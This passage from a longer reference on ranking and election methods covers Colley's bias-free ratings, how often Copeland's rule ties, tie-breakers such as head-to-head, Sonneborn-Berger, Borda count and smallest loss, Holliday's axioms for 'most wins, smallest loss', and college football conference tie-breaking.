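In 2023 and 2024 the two chose the same teams and differed only in the seeding. Seven or eight at-large places are usually available, so one or two changes in a season is a modest difference, though it matters a great deal to the teams affected.

Feldman and Bomparola also argue that their picks were better. Against opponents of equal strength, the teams Powerwise picked had done one to two goals a game better than the teams the committee picked. This is weak evidence, because Power Ratings reward goal margins and so naturally favor teams with good margins in those same games. Tournament results would be a fairer test, but the teams left out never played in the tournament.

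### Adjusting the totals for opponents

A ranking can count only the games that were played and correct for who played whom, rather than invent results for the missing ones. Wesley Colley's method, described in *Colley’s Bias Free College Football Ranking Method*, does this using only wins and losses. It was one of six computer rankings in the Bowl Championship Series, which matched the top two college football teams for the national title from 1998 until a playoff with a selection committee replaced it.

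The starting point is a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. A team with W wins in g games has the rating

r = (1 + W) / (2 + g).

A team that hasn't played is at 1/2, a team that has won its only game is at 2/3, and one that has lost its only game is at 1/3. To bring in the opponents, Colley writes W as (W − L)/2 + g/2. The second term is half a point for each game, as if every opponent were average. Replacing each half with the opponent's actual rating gives one equation for each team i:

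(2 + gᵢ)rᵢ − Σⱼ rⱼ = 1 + (Wᵢ − Lᵢ)/2,

where the sum runs over the opponents that team i has played. A computer solves all the equations together, and the ratings always average 1/2.

Colley illustrates this with five teams that have played seven of their ten possible games. Team a beat c, b beat e, c beat b and d, d beat a, and e beat a and c.

| Team | Record | Opponents | Colley rating |
|---|---|---|---|
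| e | 2–1 | a, b, c | 0.587 |
| b | 1–1 | c, e | 0.522 |
| c | 2–2 | a, b, d, e | 0.500 |
| d | 1–1 | a, c | 0.478 |
| a | 1–2 | c, d, e | 0.413 |

Ranking by wins alone would tie c and e for first, and ranking by wins minus losses would tie b, c and d for second. Colley's ratings separate all five. They place b above d, which has the same record, because b's opponents were stronger.

That separation depends on the missing games. In a complete round robin of n teams, each team plays n − 1 games and its opponents are everyone else. The ratings add up to n/2, so the opponents' ratings add up to n/2 − rᵢ. Putting this into the equation, with Lᵢ = n − 1 − Wᵢ, gives

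(n + 2)rᵢ = Wᵢ + 3/2.

The rating now depends only on the team's own wins, so teams rank in the order of their Copeland scores and tied scores stay tied. In the four-candidate election that opened this reference, A and B, with two wins each, would both get 3.5/6, or 0.583, and C and D would both get 2.5/6, or 0.417. Strength of schedule can't separate A and B because they have faced the same opponents, apart from each other.

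When the schedule is incomplete, adjusting for opponents can cause a win to lower a team's rating. A win over team j adds 1/2 + rⱼ to one side of the calculation for team i and an extra game to the other, so it lowers i's rating if rⱼ is more than half a point below rᵢ. The RPI had the same problem in ice hockey, and the sport's manual removed wins that lowered a team's average. The NPI also drops such wins, but only after a team has kept a minimum number of wins, which the men's committee set at 12.

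A missing game can also affect teams that did not play in it. In 2010, Colley's data left out a playoff game between Appalachian State and Western Illinois, two lower-division teams. The omission put LSU ahead of Boise State in Colley's ranking. The two were so close in the overall Bowl Championship Series standings that it also put LSU tenth and Boise State eleventh there, instead of the reverse.

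Burer tested how often this could happen by reversing single games from the 2006 to 2011 seasons between teams that had each won less than 30% of their games. Each reversal moved the top 25 teams a combined total of about 5 places on average. The largest total, 20, came from reversing Marshall's win over Rice in 2007. That change moved West Virginia, which had beaten Marshall, from seventh to eleventh, and swapped Virginia Tech and LSU at the top.

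Some movement in the ranking is reasonable, since West Virginia's win over Marshall would have been worth less if Marshall had lost to Rice, but Burer thinks four places is too many. The paper proposes a version of Colley's method that looks for ratings that hold up even if a chosen number of such games had gone the other way. The problem wouldn't arise in a complete round robin, where reversing Marshall's win would change only the ratings of Marshall and Rice.

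Park and Newman fill the gaps left by unplayed games with an argument that fans often use. If A beat B and B beat C, then A has an indirect win over C, even if the two never met. Their score adds up a team's direct wins and its indirect wins through one other team, through two, and so on, then subtracts its losses counted in the same way. Each extra step multiplies the value of a win or loss by a fixed factor. If that factor is zero, the score is direct wins minus direct losses.

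Cycles limit how large the factor can be. A chain of indirect wins can go round a cycle forever, so the total grows without end unless each step counts for much less than the one before. In the seasons from 1998 to 2004, the limit was between 0.24 and 0.29. Park and Newman report that no season has been without cycles, though any factor would work in such a season.

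## Why several candidates often share the top score

The tie between A and B in the four-candidate election above was bound to happen. Counting the wins proves that an election with three or four candidates, no tied head-to-head contests, and no Condorcet winner always has a tie for the top score.

### Counting the wins

Each decisive contest produces one win, so n candidates share n(n − 1)/2 wins.

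Three candidates share three wins. If nobody wins twice, each must have exactly one, and all three tie.

Four candidates have six pairwise contests, so there are six wins among them. Without a Condorcet winner, no candidate has three wins. If only one candidate had two, the other three would have at most one each, for a total of at most five. So at least two candidates must have two wins each and tie for first. The scores are either 2, 2, 1, 1, as in the election above, or 2, 2, 2, 0.

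Five candidates have ten pairwise contests between them, with ten wins to divide, so one candidate can lead alone. Suppose A beats B, C and D but loses to E. B beats C, C beats D, D beats B, and all three beat E. The scores are then 3 for A, 2 each for B, C and D, and 1 for E. A wins outright under Copeland's rule despite losing to E, who comes last.

With five candidates and no Condorcet winner, one candidate can lead alone only if the scores are 3, 2, 2, 2, 1. The leader must have three wins, and the other four can have at most two each, so they can share the remaining seven wins only as 2, 2, 2, 1. All five can also have the same score. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, notes that five candidates can each lose twice, but four cannot, because that would take eight losses in six contests.

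The argument for small fields also applies to larger ones in which only a few candidates are in contention. In the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it, each member has the same number of wins against outsiders, so only the contests inside the group can separate them. If the group has three or four members, at least two of them tie for first. A sole Copeland winner who is not a Condorcet winner therefore needs a group of at least five, however many candidates are running.

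### How often a missing winner means a tie

Darlington (2016), in *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All*, measured how often these ties occur in larger fields. In the simulation, 75 voters each gave every candidate a random rating, so all rankings were equally likely. For each field size from 3 to 10 candidates, Darlington collected 10,000 elections with no Condorcet winner and counted those with a Copeland tie.

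The table lists these counts beside the chance that random ballots produce no Condorcet winner. Those chances are for a very large electorate and come from *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020). Multiplying the two gives a rough chance that a random election ends in a tie for first place.

| Candidates | Chance of no Condorcet winner | Ties in 10,000 elections without one | Chance of a tie in any election |
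|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 10,000 | 9% |
| 4 | 18% | 10,000 | 18% |
| 5 | 25% | 8,656 | 22% |
| 6 | 32% | 7,565 | 24% |
| 7 | 37% | 6,650 | 25% |
| 8 | 42% | 5,966 | 25% |
| 9 | 45% | 5,490 | 25% |
| 10 | 49% | 5,041 | 25% |

As the number of candidates grows, more elections lack a Condorcet winner, but a smaller share of those elections end in a tie for first place. From seven candidates to ten, the two trends cancel out, and about a quarter of random elections have a tie for first place.

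Harrison-Trainor also calculated the chance of each set of scores with five candidates, which shows where the ties come from:

| Scores | Candidates sharing first | Chance in a random election | Share of elections without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 8.3% | 33% |
| 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 6.8% | 27% |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 6.5% | 26% |
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | None | 3.4% | 14% |
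| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 0.1% | under 1% |

Candidates tie for first place in about 86% of the elections without a Condorcet winner, which agrees with Darlington's 8,656 in 10,000. The agreement is good evidence for both figures, since one comes from a simulation with 75 voters and the other from a calculation for an unlimited number of voters.

Adding voters doesn't necessarily remove a score tie, because the score ignores margins. Harrison-Trainor proved that every possible pattern of wins and losses has a probability that stays above some fixed positive level, however many random voters there are. The chance of a score tie therefore never shrinks to zero. With four candidates it even rises a little, because the chance of a Condorcet winner falls from 89% with three voters to 82% with a very large number. Rules that compare margins seldom tie in a large electorate, because two margins are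 rarely exactly equal.

Darlington calls the rate of ties unacceptable and argues that any tie-breaker added to Copeland's rule would "in effect produce an entirely different system". With four candidates this is nearly true by definition. Copeland's rule picks a winner by itself only when there is a Condorcet winner, whom any sensible rule might be expected to elect anyway. In the other elections it only rules out one or two of the four candidates and leaves the choice among the rest to the tie-breaker. Darlington was arguing for minimax, a rival rule, but the counts don't depend on that preference.

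### Ties in a very large field

Ties for the top score eventually become unlikely as competitors are added, but it takes a great many competitors. The standard model is a round robin in which every game has a winner and each player has an even chance in every game. In a 1967 book on the theory of gambling, Richard Epstein stated without proof that the chance of a single top scorer approaches 1 as the number of players grows. A survey of unsolved problems still listed the statement as open in 1984. *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score* (Malinovsky and Moon, 2022) proved it.

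Their proof has two steps. With n players, the average score is (n − 1)/2 and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is √(n − 1)/2. The highest score is close to

(n − 1)/2 + (√(n − 1)/2) · √(2 ln(n − 1)).

Malinovsky and Moon set a threshold slightly below this value and show that at least one player almost certainly scores above it. They then show that the expected number of tied pairs above the threshold shrinks towards zero. If at least one player is above the threshold and no two players there are tied, only one player has the top score.

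The leaders separate because the scores spread out faster than the number of players near the top increases. With 10,000 players, the gap between first and second averages roughly a dozen wins. In smaller fields the gap is often zero, as Malinovsky and Moon's figures show. They calculated the first three exactly and estimated the others by simulation:

| Players | Chance of a sole leader |
|---|---|
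| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 12 | 62% |
| 30 | 69% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

The first two values follow from the counts above. A sole leader among four players must win all three games. Each player has a 1 in 8 chance of doing that, and only one can, so the chance of a sole leader is 4/8. Five players can produce 1,024 sets of results. Somebody wins every game in 320 of them, and the scores are 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 in another 280, so there is a sole leader in 600, or 59%.

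When nobody wins every game, elections tie for first place more often than coin-toss games do. In the same count, 280 of the 704 sets of coin-toss results with no undefeated candidate have a sole leader, or 40%, compared with 14% for random ballots. Each voter's ballot is a consistent ranking, so a candidate who beats one rival is more likely to beat the others too. Nearly even results with a sole leader, such as 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, are therefore much rarer than they would be if the contests were independent.

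The chance of a sole leader doesn't always rise as a small field grows. It is 63% for six players but 58% for seven. Epstein's book gave 63% for eight players, which Malinovsky and Moon corrected to 60%.

Malinovsky (2024) showed in *More on Round-Robin Tournament Models with a Unique Maximum Score* that the limit also holds when games can be drawn. Malinovsky later proved, in *Distinct Extreme Scores in Random Round-Robin Tournaments* (2026), that in a large enough field the top k scores are almost certainly all different, and so are the bottom k, provided that k grows more slowly than (n/ln n)^(1/4).

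If twelve equal teams all played one another, with each game decided by a coin toss, two or more would share first place about 38% of the time. Real teams are not equal, and this can change the results a lot. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) cites a study by Brandt and Seedig, who found that most methods of picking winners narrow the field much further on realistic data than the coin-toss model predicts.

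### How often elections lack a Condorcet winner

Darlington's tie rates apply only when there is no Condorcet winner, and in public elections there nearly always is one. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Elections | Without a Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
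| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 0 | 0% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 5,884 | 26% |

The first three collections have 16 such cases in 1,936 elections, or about one in 120. Holliday also knows of only two among more than 300 American elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* reports no robust evidence of a cycle in any of 253 opinion polls about elections in 59 countries.

Two American elections would have ended in three-way ties under Copeland's rule. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election with roughly 10,000 voters, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. Each of them also beat the other two candidates by more than 2,000 votes, so the scores were 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0. If eight voters who ranked Worlobah just above Arab had swapped them, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 Oakland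 school board election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

A 2022 election in Aberdeenshire, Scotland, followed the same pattern. Three of the eight candidates each beat the other five, and each won once and lost once against the other two, so all three would have scored 6 under Copeland's rule. Three front-runners in such a cycle always tie, however many candidates run, whereas only 60% of Darlington's random elections with eight candidates ended in a tie. If most real cycles are like these, the random model understates how often Copeland's rule produces a tie when there is no Condorcet winner.

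Simulations with random ratings greatly overstate how often elections lack a Condorcet winner. Darlington also simulated voters who prefer the candidate closest to their own position on two political dimensions. With five candidates and 75 voters, it took over 12 million elections to find 20,000 without a Condorcet winner, or less than 0.2%, compared with 26% under random ratings.

Adding voters makes cycles rarer in this second model. The majority preferences of the whole population contain no cycle, and a larger sample is more likely to reflect them. With ten candidates, cycles almost disappear by the time there are 10,000 voters. Adding voters doesn't have this effect when ballots are random, because there is no underlying order for a larger sample to reflect.

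Darlington's objection is therefore correct but applies to few elections. About 99% of public elections have a Condorcet winner, and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner gives the same result in those. A tie-breaker added to Copeland's rule would matter only in the rest.

The proportion is much higher in some other settings. The internet polls were small, and those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the polls without one probably had a tied contest at the top instead of a cycle. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates these two cases for a wide range of rankings, including sports results. Of these rankings, 86% have a Condorcet winner, and another 8% have a candidate who ties at least one contest but loses none. In the other 6%, every candidate loses to another. For rankings of cities, only 37% have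 a Condorcet winner, 28% have an unbeaten city with a tie, and in about 35% every city loses to another. A club or committee choosing among many options is therefore much more likely to need its tie-breaker than a city electing its council.

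## Tie-breakers that use the same results

An organiser can often break a score tie using existing results instead of holding a playoff or another vote. Five tie-breakers work this way, and they don't always give the same result. In the four-candidate election above, A and B share first place with two wins each. The table shows the result of each tie-breaker for A and B.

| Tie-breaker | What it uses | A | B | Winner |
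|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head record | Contests between the tied candidates | Beat B | Lost to A | A |
| Second-order Copeland | Scores of the opponents each one beat | 3 | 2 | A |
| Sum of opponents' scores | Scores of every opponent | 4 | 4 | Still tied |
| Borda count | Votes won in all contests | 8 | 11 | B |
| Smallest loss | Margin of the narrowest defeat | 1 | 1 | Still tied |

A beat B 3–2, but B won its other two contests 5–0 and 4–1, so a tie-breaker that counts votes puts B ahead. One that favors the candidate with the smallest loss can't separate them, because each lost once, by a single vote.

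### Head-to-head record

The head-to-head record counts only the contests between the tied competitors. If two are tied, the one that beat the other ranks higher. If three or more are tied, their wins against one another determine their order. If two candidates in an election are tied, the one whom more voters prefer to the other ranks higher.

Its weakness is easier to see in a larger field. Suppose seven teams play a complete round robin without draws:

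| Team | Beat | Lost to | Record | Scores of teams beaten | Scores of all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | V, W, X, Y | Q, U | 4–2 | 12 | 17 |
| Q | P, U, X, Y | V, W | 4–2 | 11 | 17 |
| V | Q, U, W | P, X, Y | 3–3 | 8 | 18 |
| W | Q, U, Y | P, V, X | 3–3 | 8 | 18 |
| X | U, V, W | P, Q, Y | 3–3 | 7 | 18 |
| Y | U, V, X | P, Q, W | 3–3 | 7 | 18 |
| U | P | Q, V, W, X, Y | 1–5 | 4 | 20 |

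P and Q share first place, and the head-to-head tie-breaker puts Q first because Q beat P. But P went 4–1 against the other five teams, while Q went 3–2. In a complete round robin without draws, two teams can tie only if the one that lost their game has the better record against their common opponents. Picking Q gives their game, which the standings already count, more weight than the other ten.

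Head-to-head results can't break a three-way tie in which each competitor has beaten one of the others. In random elections with five candidates, about two-thirds of ties for first place involve only two candidates, and head-to-head results can always break those. Nearly all the rest are three-way cycles of this kind.

### Second-order Copeland

Second-order Copeland adds up the scores of the opponents that each tied competitor beat. Sports leagues call it strength of victory. If S is an opponent's score, the tie-breaking total is

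(sum of S over opponents beaten) + ½ (sum of S over opponents drawn).

In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) named the second-order Copeland rule and showed that it makes an election computationally hard to manipulate. They noted that the international and United States chess federations already used it or something very close to it. Chess players call the tie-breaking total the Sonneborn-Berger score. A player who beats an opponent with 6 points and loses to one with 4 adds 6 to this score. The opposite results add 4, and two draws add 5.

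In the seven-team league, all four of P's wins came against 3–3 teams, for a total of 12. Q's wins over P, X and Y are worth 10, and its win over U adds 1. P ranks first by 12 to 11, although Q beat P head-to-head.

Seven is the smallest field in which the head-to-head result and the sum of beaten opponents' scores can favor different teams when exactly two teams share first place. In a smaller round robin without draws, both leaders would have lost only once. Suppose Q beat P and lost only to Z. Then P beat everyone except Q, and Q's sum exceeds P's by the difference between P's score and Z's. Z scored less than P because Z did not share first place, so both tie-breakers pick Q.

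The two tie-breakers also rank the middle of the seven-team table differently. Among the four 3–3 teams, X and Y each won two of their three games against the others and V and W each won one, so head-to-head puts X and Y in front. Second-order Copeland puts V and W in front because they beat Q.

The argument for second-order Copeland is that a win over a strong opponent is more impressive than a win over a weak one. But in a complete round robin, if one of two tied competitors beat stronger opponents, it also lost to weaker ones. P's opponents have 17 wins, of which 12 belong to the teams P beat and 5 to the teams that beat P. For Q, the split is 11 and 6. P ranks first because one of its two losses was to the worst team in the league, which is an odd reason to rank it higher. Davidson's statistical model doesn't help to choose between rewarding better wins and penalizing worse losses, because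 in a complete round robin it rates players with equal totals as equally strong, whoever they beat.

The total also depends on games between other teams. If U had beaten V, both would have finished 2–4. P's total would have dropped to 11 and Q's would have risen to 12, so Q would have ranked first even though neither leader's results had changed.

Second-order Copeland also can't separate a three-way cycle at the top if the three leaders have beaten the same outsiders. With five or fewer candidates and no tied contests, it can't break any tie that head-to-head can't break. The tied candidates in these elections are interchangeable, because each has beaten and lost to candidates with the same scores. No tie-breaker that looks only at who beat whom can choose fairly between them, so the organiser has to use the margins or something other than the results.

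### The sum of all opponents' scores

Adding up the scores of every opponent, beaten or not, measures the strength of a competitor's schedule. It can't break a tie in a complete round robin. If all the scores add up to T and a competitor has scored S, the opponents' scores add up to

T − S.

Tied competitors have the same S, so the sum of their opponents' scores is also the same. The seven teams have 21 wins between them, and P and Q have 4 each, so P's opponents have 17 wins in total and so do Q's. The sums are equal under any points system, including three points for a win.

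The sum of opponents' scores is useful when competitors have faced different opponents. Chess players call it the Buchholz score and use it in Swiss tournaments, where each player meets only some of the field, usually opponents with similar scores. The All India Chess Federation's *tie break regulations* start with a version of Buchholz for national Swiss championships. Their other list is head-to-head, Sonneborn-Berger, number of wins, and then wins with the black pieces. The European Chess Union's *Scoring and tie-breaking system* also begins its round-robin list with head-to-head and Sonneborn-Berger. The Tata Steel Chess Tournament's *Tiebreak regulations* start the same way for first place in the 2026 Challengers section, followed by the number of games played with black and then drawing lots.

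So chess organisers would put Q ahead of P, and would use Sonneborn-Berger only if head-to-head results left players level. The official tie-breaks of FIDE, the international chess federation, also include the Koya system, which counts only points won against opponents who scored at least half of the possible points. In the seven-team league, this excludes games against U, so P ranks ahead of Q by 4 points to 3.

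When a player withdraws, the unplayed games lower that player's score and therefore the totals of earlier opponents, which complicates all of these sums. FIDE changed how it treats unplayed games in the regulations that took effect on 1 March 2026. The new regulations also add tie-breaks so that organisers draw lots less often.

### Total margin and the Borda count

Two tie-breakers use the votes or points in each contest as well as who won. One is the total margin, which is a competitor's votes or points across all contests minus those of its opponents. In sport it is called the points difference or goal difference. *Tournament Elections with Round-Robin Primaries* (Foley, 2021) proposes it for elections modelled on sports leagues, to separate candidates with the same number of wins and losses.

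Dasgupta and Maskin (2004), in *The Fairest Vote of All*, had made nearly the same proposal. If nobody beats every opponent, they would take the candidates with the most pairwise wins and elect the one with the highest Borda count. When every voter ranks every candidate, the Borda count and the total margin give the same order. A candidate's Borda count is the number of votes it receives in all its contests. With N voters and n candidates, there are N(n − 1) votes in those contests, so

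total margin = 2 × (Borda count) − N(n − 1).

Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates, with 30 voting A-B-C, 30 voting B-C-A, 25 voting C-A-B and 15 voting C-B-A. Every candidate wins one contest and loses one:

| | v. A | v. B | v. C | Wins | Borda count | Total margin | Loses by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55–45 | 30–70 | 1 | 85 | −30 | 40 |
| B | 45–55 | – | 60–40 | 1 | 105 | +10 | 10 |
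| C | 70–30 | 40–60 | – | 1 | 110 | +20 | 20 |

C wins on the Borda count, largely because of its big win over A. Head-to-head results, second-order Copeland and the sum of opponents' scores all leave the three candidates tied.

The Borda count's main fault is that weak candidates can change the result. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, joins this election. The 30 A-B-C voters rank D third, just above C, and everyone else ranks D last. D loses to C by 70–30 and gets no votes against A or B, so A, B and C are still tied, now with two wins each. But C falls from first to third in the Borda count, with 180 points to B's 205 and A's 185.

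Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate this problem with a stylised American presidential election. Bush wins the Borda count, but Gore would win it if Bush's supporters moved Gore above Buchanan, even though nobody had changed their mind about Gore and Bush. They use this example to argue for majority rule over the Borda count, yet they use the Borda count to break ties. The problem matters less there, because the count can choose only among candidates who already have the most wins.

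Counting points only among the tied candidates would stop D from affecting the result here, and C would still win. But with only two tied candidates, this method just gives the head-to-head result.

Voters can also exploit the Borda count by ranking a rival below their true preference. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, show how this could have worked in the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House. Nick Begich, a Republican, would have beaten both the Democrat Mary Peltola and the Republican Sarah Palin in pairwise contests. Suppose that Peltola supporters making up 12% of all voters had ranked Palin second instead of Begich. Palin would then have beaten Begich by 4 percentage points, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 3, and Peltola would have beaten Palin by 4. The Borda count would have elected Peltola, with 200.5 points to Palin's 200 and Begich's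 199.5.

Foley and Maskin present this as a fault of the Borda count, but breaking the tie by smallest loss would also have elected Peltola, whose 3-point loss is the narrowest of the three. They suggest that when there is no Condorcet winner, the candidate who comes first in the fewest different rankings should drop out, not counting any ranking that fewer than 5% of voters used. That would have been Palin, and Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 46% to 43%. This method needs the full ballots, since the pairwise results don't show how many voters chose each ranking.

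### Smallest loss

This tie-breaker picks the tied competitor with the narrowest defeat. In the 100-ballot election, B lost to A by 10 votes, C lost to B by 20 and A lost to C by 40, so B wins.

One argument for B is that it is the closest to being a Condorcet winner. If 11 more voters ranked B first, B would beat everyone. C would need 21 and A would need 41. Another argument is that B's victory would disappoint the smallest majority. If B wins, 55 voters would rather have had A. If C wins, 60 would rather have had B, and if A wins, 70 would rather have had C. With three candidates and no tied contests, picking the candidate with the narrowest loss is also Condorcet's own method, and Holliday points out that many modern rules reduce to it.

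The argument for C is that choosing the candidate with the smallest loss bases the decision on only one contest, ignoring how heavily C beat A and how well each candidate did overall. In sport, the margin of a single game also depends heavily on luck.

A small change in the votes can make the Borda count and the smallest loss pick different winners. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a cycle in which 35% of voters rank Gore-Bush-Nader, 33% rank Bush-Nader-Gore and 32% rank Nader-Gore-Bush. Both tie-breakers pick Gore. Foley and Maskin use the same cycle with shares of 35%, 34% and 31%, and with x, y and z in place of Gore, Bush and Nader. There the smallest loss picks x, but the Borda count picks y.

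In the three-way cycle in Oakland's 2022 school board election, smallest loss and total margin would have elected different candidates. Smallest loss would have elected Mike Hutchinson, who lost to Pecolia Manigo by 46 votes, the smallest loss of the three. Total margin would have elected Nick Resnick, whose total of 557 − 299 = 258 was five votes more than Hutchinson's 299 − 46 = 253.

### Axioms for "most wins, smallest loss"

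Holliday (2025) proposes electing the candidate with the most pairwise wins and breaking any tie by smallest loss. The paper sets out five conditions, or axioms, that a voting rule ought to meet:

- **Proximity to Condorcet:** Suppose A would become a Condorcet winner if its margin in one contest improved by n votes, but B would not even if its margins in all contests improved by n. Then B must not win.
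- **Independence of irrelevant defeats:** If A wins, a change in the result between two other candidates must not make B the winner.
- **Win monotonicity:** If A wins, and one of A's victories and one of B's victories over someone other than A grow by the same amount, A still wins.
- **Win dominance:** If A beats B, and also beats everyone B beats by at least as much, then B must not win.
- **Rare ties:** If no two contests have the same margin, there is only one winner.

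Holliday proves that when there are at most four candidates and no two margins are equal, any margin-based rule that meets all five conditions picks the same winner as "most wins, smallest loss". None of the five conditions is redundant, because for each one there is a rule that violates it but meets the other four.

The Proximity to Condorcet axiom covers only clear cases. If A has lost once, by 6 votes, and B has lost twice, by 4 and 2, then A is closer to being a Condorcet winner if we count the results that would have to change, but B is closer if we count the voters who would have to join. The axiom doesn't cover this case, so it has to be settled using the other four.

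A step from the proof shows how they do so. In the pattern of wins from the four-candidate election, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Suppose some rule elected D. By win monotonicity, D would still win if D's victory over A and B's victory over C both grew by the same large amount. Suppose C then beat A instead, by the largest margin of all. Win dominance now rules out D, because C beats D and also beats A by more than D does. Proximity to Condorcet rules out A and C, who have bigger losses than B's only loss, so B must win. But by independence of irrelevant defeats, changing only the result between A and C can't move the win from D to B, so the rule could not have elected D.

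Many organisers would want to use head-to-head first and turn to the smallest loss among the tied candidates only if that failed. Holliday shows that this breaks two of the axioms. In a larger election with the same pattern of wins, A beat B by 10 votes, D beat A by 20 and B beat D by 30. A and B have two wins each, and head-to-head elects A. If D had beaten C instead of losing, A, B and D would have two wins each and form a cycle, and the smallest loss would elect B. The choice between A and B would therefore depend on the contest between C and D. Electing A in the original case also breaks proximity to Condorcet, because B needed a swing of only 11 votes in one contest to beat everyone, while A needed 21.

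C is a spoiler in this election as well. If C had not run, A, B and D would have had one win each, and B would have won because its loss was the smallest. With C in the race, A wins, even though B beats C. Holliday calls the condition that rules this out "immunity to spoilers". The table compares four rules on all six conditions.

| Condition | Most wins, then smallest loss | Most wins, then head-to-head, then smallest loss | Most wins, then Borda count | Minimax |
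|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity to Condorcet | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant defeats | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Win monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Win dominance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rare ties | Yes | Yes | Almost | Yes |
| Immunity to spoilers | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The Borda count can fail to break a tie even when no two contests have the same margin, because different margins can add up to the same total. For example, margins of 13, 3 and −1 add up to 15, and so do margins of 11, 7 and −3. This would be extremely rare in a large election.

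Minimax elects the candidate whose worst loss is smallest, without counting wins first. It fails only win dominance, which Holliday concedes is probably the least compelling of the axioms. Darlington, who prefers minimax, shows why with an example of a mayoral election with 605 voters. A loses to C by 201 votes, B loses to A by 201 and C loses to B by 203. D loses to all three, but by only one vote each time. If a single voter moved D from last place to first, D would be the Condorcet winner. Minimax elects D, but "most wins, smallest loss" excludes D for having no wins and then can't choose between A and B. However, electing D means choosing a candidate who loses to each of the others, even if narrowly.

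For five candidates, Holliday replaces proximity to Condorcet with proximity to Copeland, which measures how close a candidate is to having the most wins outright. With immunity to spoilers added, the conditions again lead to "most wins, smallest loss". Holliday admits that the new axiom assumes a candidate with the most wins should be elected, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that. It is also unknown whether all the conditions for five candidates are necessary, or which conditions would single out the rule for six or more.

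With five candidates, a tied candidate can have more than one loss, so the method must specify which one counts. It compares each tied candidate's smallest loss, whereas an earlier version compared their worst losses. The two versions differ only if all five candidates have two wins and two losses, which happens in about 0.1% of random elections. If A lost by 6 and 2, B lost by 4 and 4, and everyone else lost by more, the earlier version would elect B and the new one elects A. A needs to reverse only the 2-vote loss to have the most wins outright. Holliday also thinks voters would find "smallest loss" easier to understand than "the candidate whose worst loss is smallest".

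If two candidates are still tied, Holliday suggests comparing their second-smallest losses, and so on, before drawing lots. A tied contest would count as half a win for each side.

Holliday designed the rule for general elections like Alaska's, in which four candidates advance from an open primary. Alaska currently uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes until someone has a majority. The campaign group Better Choices for Democracy promotes "most wins, smallest loss" under the name Consensus Choice Voting. In *How Consensus Choice Voting Could Strengthen U.S. Democracy*, published in Social Impact Review, Foley also argues for consensus choice, with three to five finalists, but doesn't discuss how to break a tie.

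Some supporters of pairwise voting accept other tie-breakers. *Ranked Robin*, a page by the American voting reform group Equal Vote, lists several acceptable ways to settle a cycle, including choosing the candidate with the most first-choice votes or the one with the smallest worst loss. Equal Vote considers disagreement about tie-breakers the main barrier to the method's adoption in the United States, and advises organisers to choose a practical one in advance and keep to it. Foley and Maskin think the choice of tie-breaker matters little, apart from the risk of strategic voting, because nearly every real election has a Condorcet winner.

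## The tie-breaking rules of college football

College football's biggest conferences rank their members by winning percentage in games against one another. The top two teams meet in a championship game in early December, and the winner gets an automatic place in the national playoff. If three teams tie for first place, or two tie for second, the conference needs a tie-breaker to choose who plays in that game.

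### Too many teams for a round robin

Through 2023, the Southeastern Conference (SEC) and the Big Ten each had two divisions, whose winners played for the conference title. Teams in the same division played one another every year, so any two teams tied for first had already met. CBS Sports' *Big Ten football tiebreakers* notes that a Big Ten division needed a tiebreaker beyond the head-to-head result only when three or more teams were tied. Both conferences added members and dropped their divisions in 2024. The Atlantic Coast Conference (ACC) also ranks its teams in a single table.

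| Conference | Teams | League games per team, 2026 | Pairs that meet | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 16 | 9 | 72 of 120 | 60% |
| ACC | 17 | 8 or 9 | 74 of 136 | 54% |
| Big Ten | 18 | 9 | 81 of 153 | 53% |

The ACC's schedule is uneven partly because its 17 teams can't all play nine league games. Every game involves two teams, and 17 × 9 is odd. From 2027, one team a year will play eight. In 2026, according to the ACC, five teams play eight because they had already scheduled strong opponents from outside the league.

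The SEC moved from eight league games to nine in 2026. Each team has three permanent opponents and six that change, so it plays all 15 others within two years, as theScore's *SEC to implement 9-game conference football schedule in 2026* describes. This evens out the schedule over time but doesn't help break a tie between two teams that didn't play each other in a given season.

Ties are unavoidable in tables like these, because nine games allow only ten records, from 9–0 to 0–9, for 16 or more teams. In 2025, several teams tied at the top of five of the nine conferences without divisions (FootballScoop, 2026).

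Head-to-head results can settle a two-team tie only if the teams have played each other, as 60% of pairs do in the SEC and 53% do in the Big Ten. Three-way ties are harder to settle. If the schedule were random, three given teams would all have played one another about 18% of the time in the SEC and 12% in the Big Ten, and even then their results might form a cycle. If games between tied teams were coin tosses, head-to-head results would separate at least one team from the other two in about 38% of three-way ties under the SEC's rules and about 20% under the Big Ten's.

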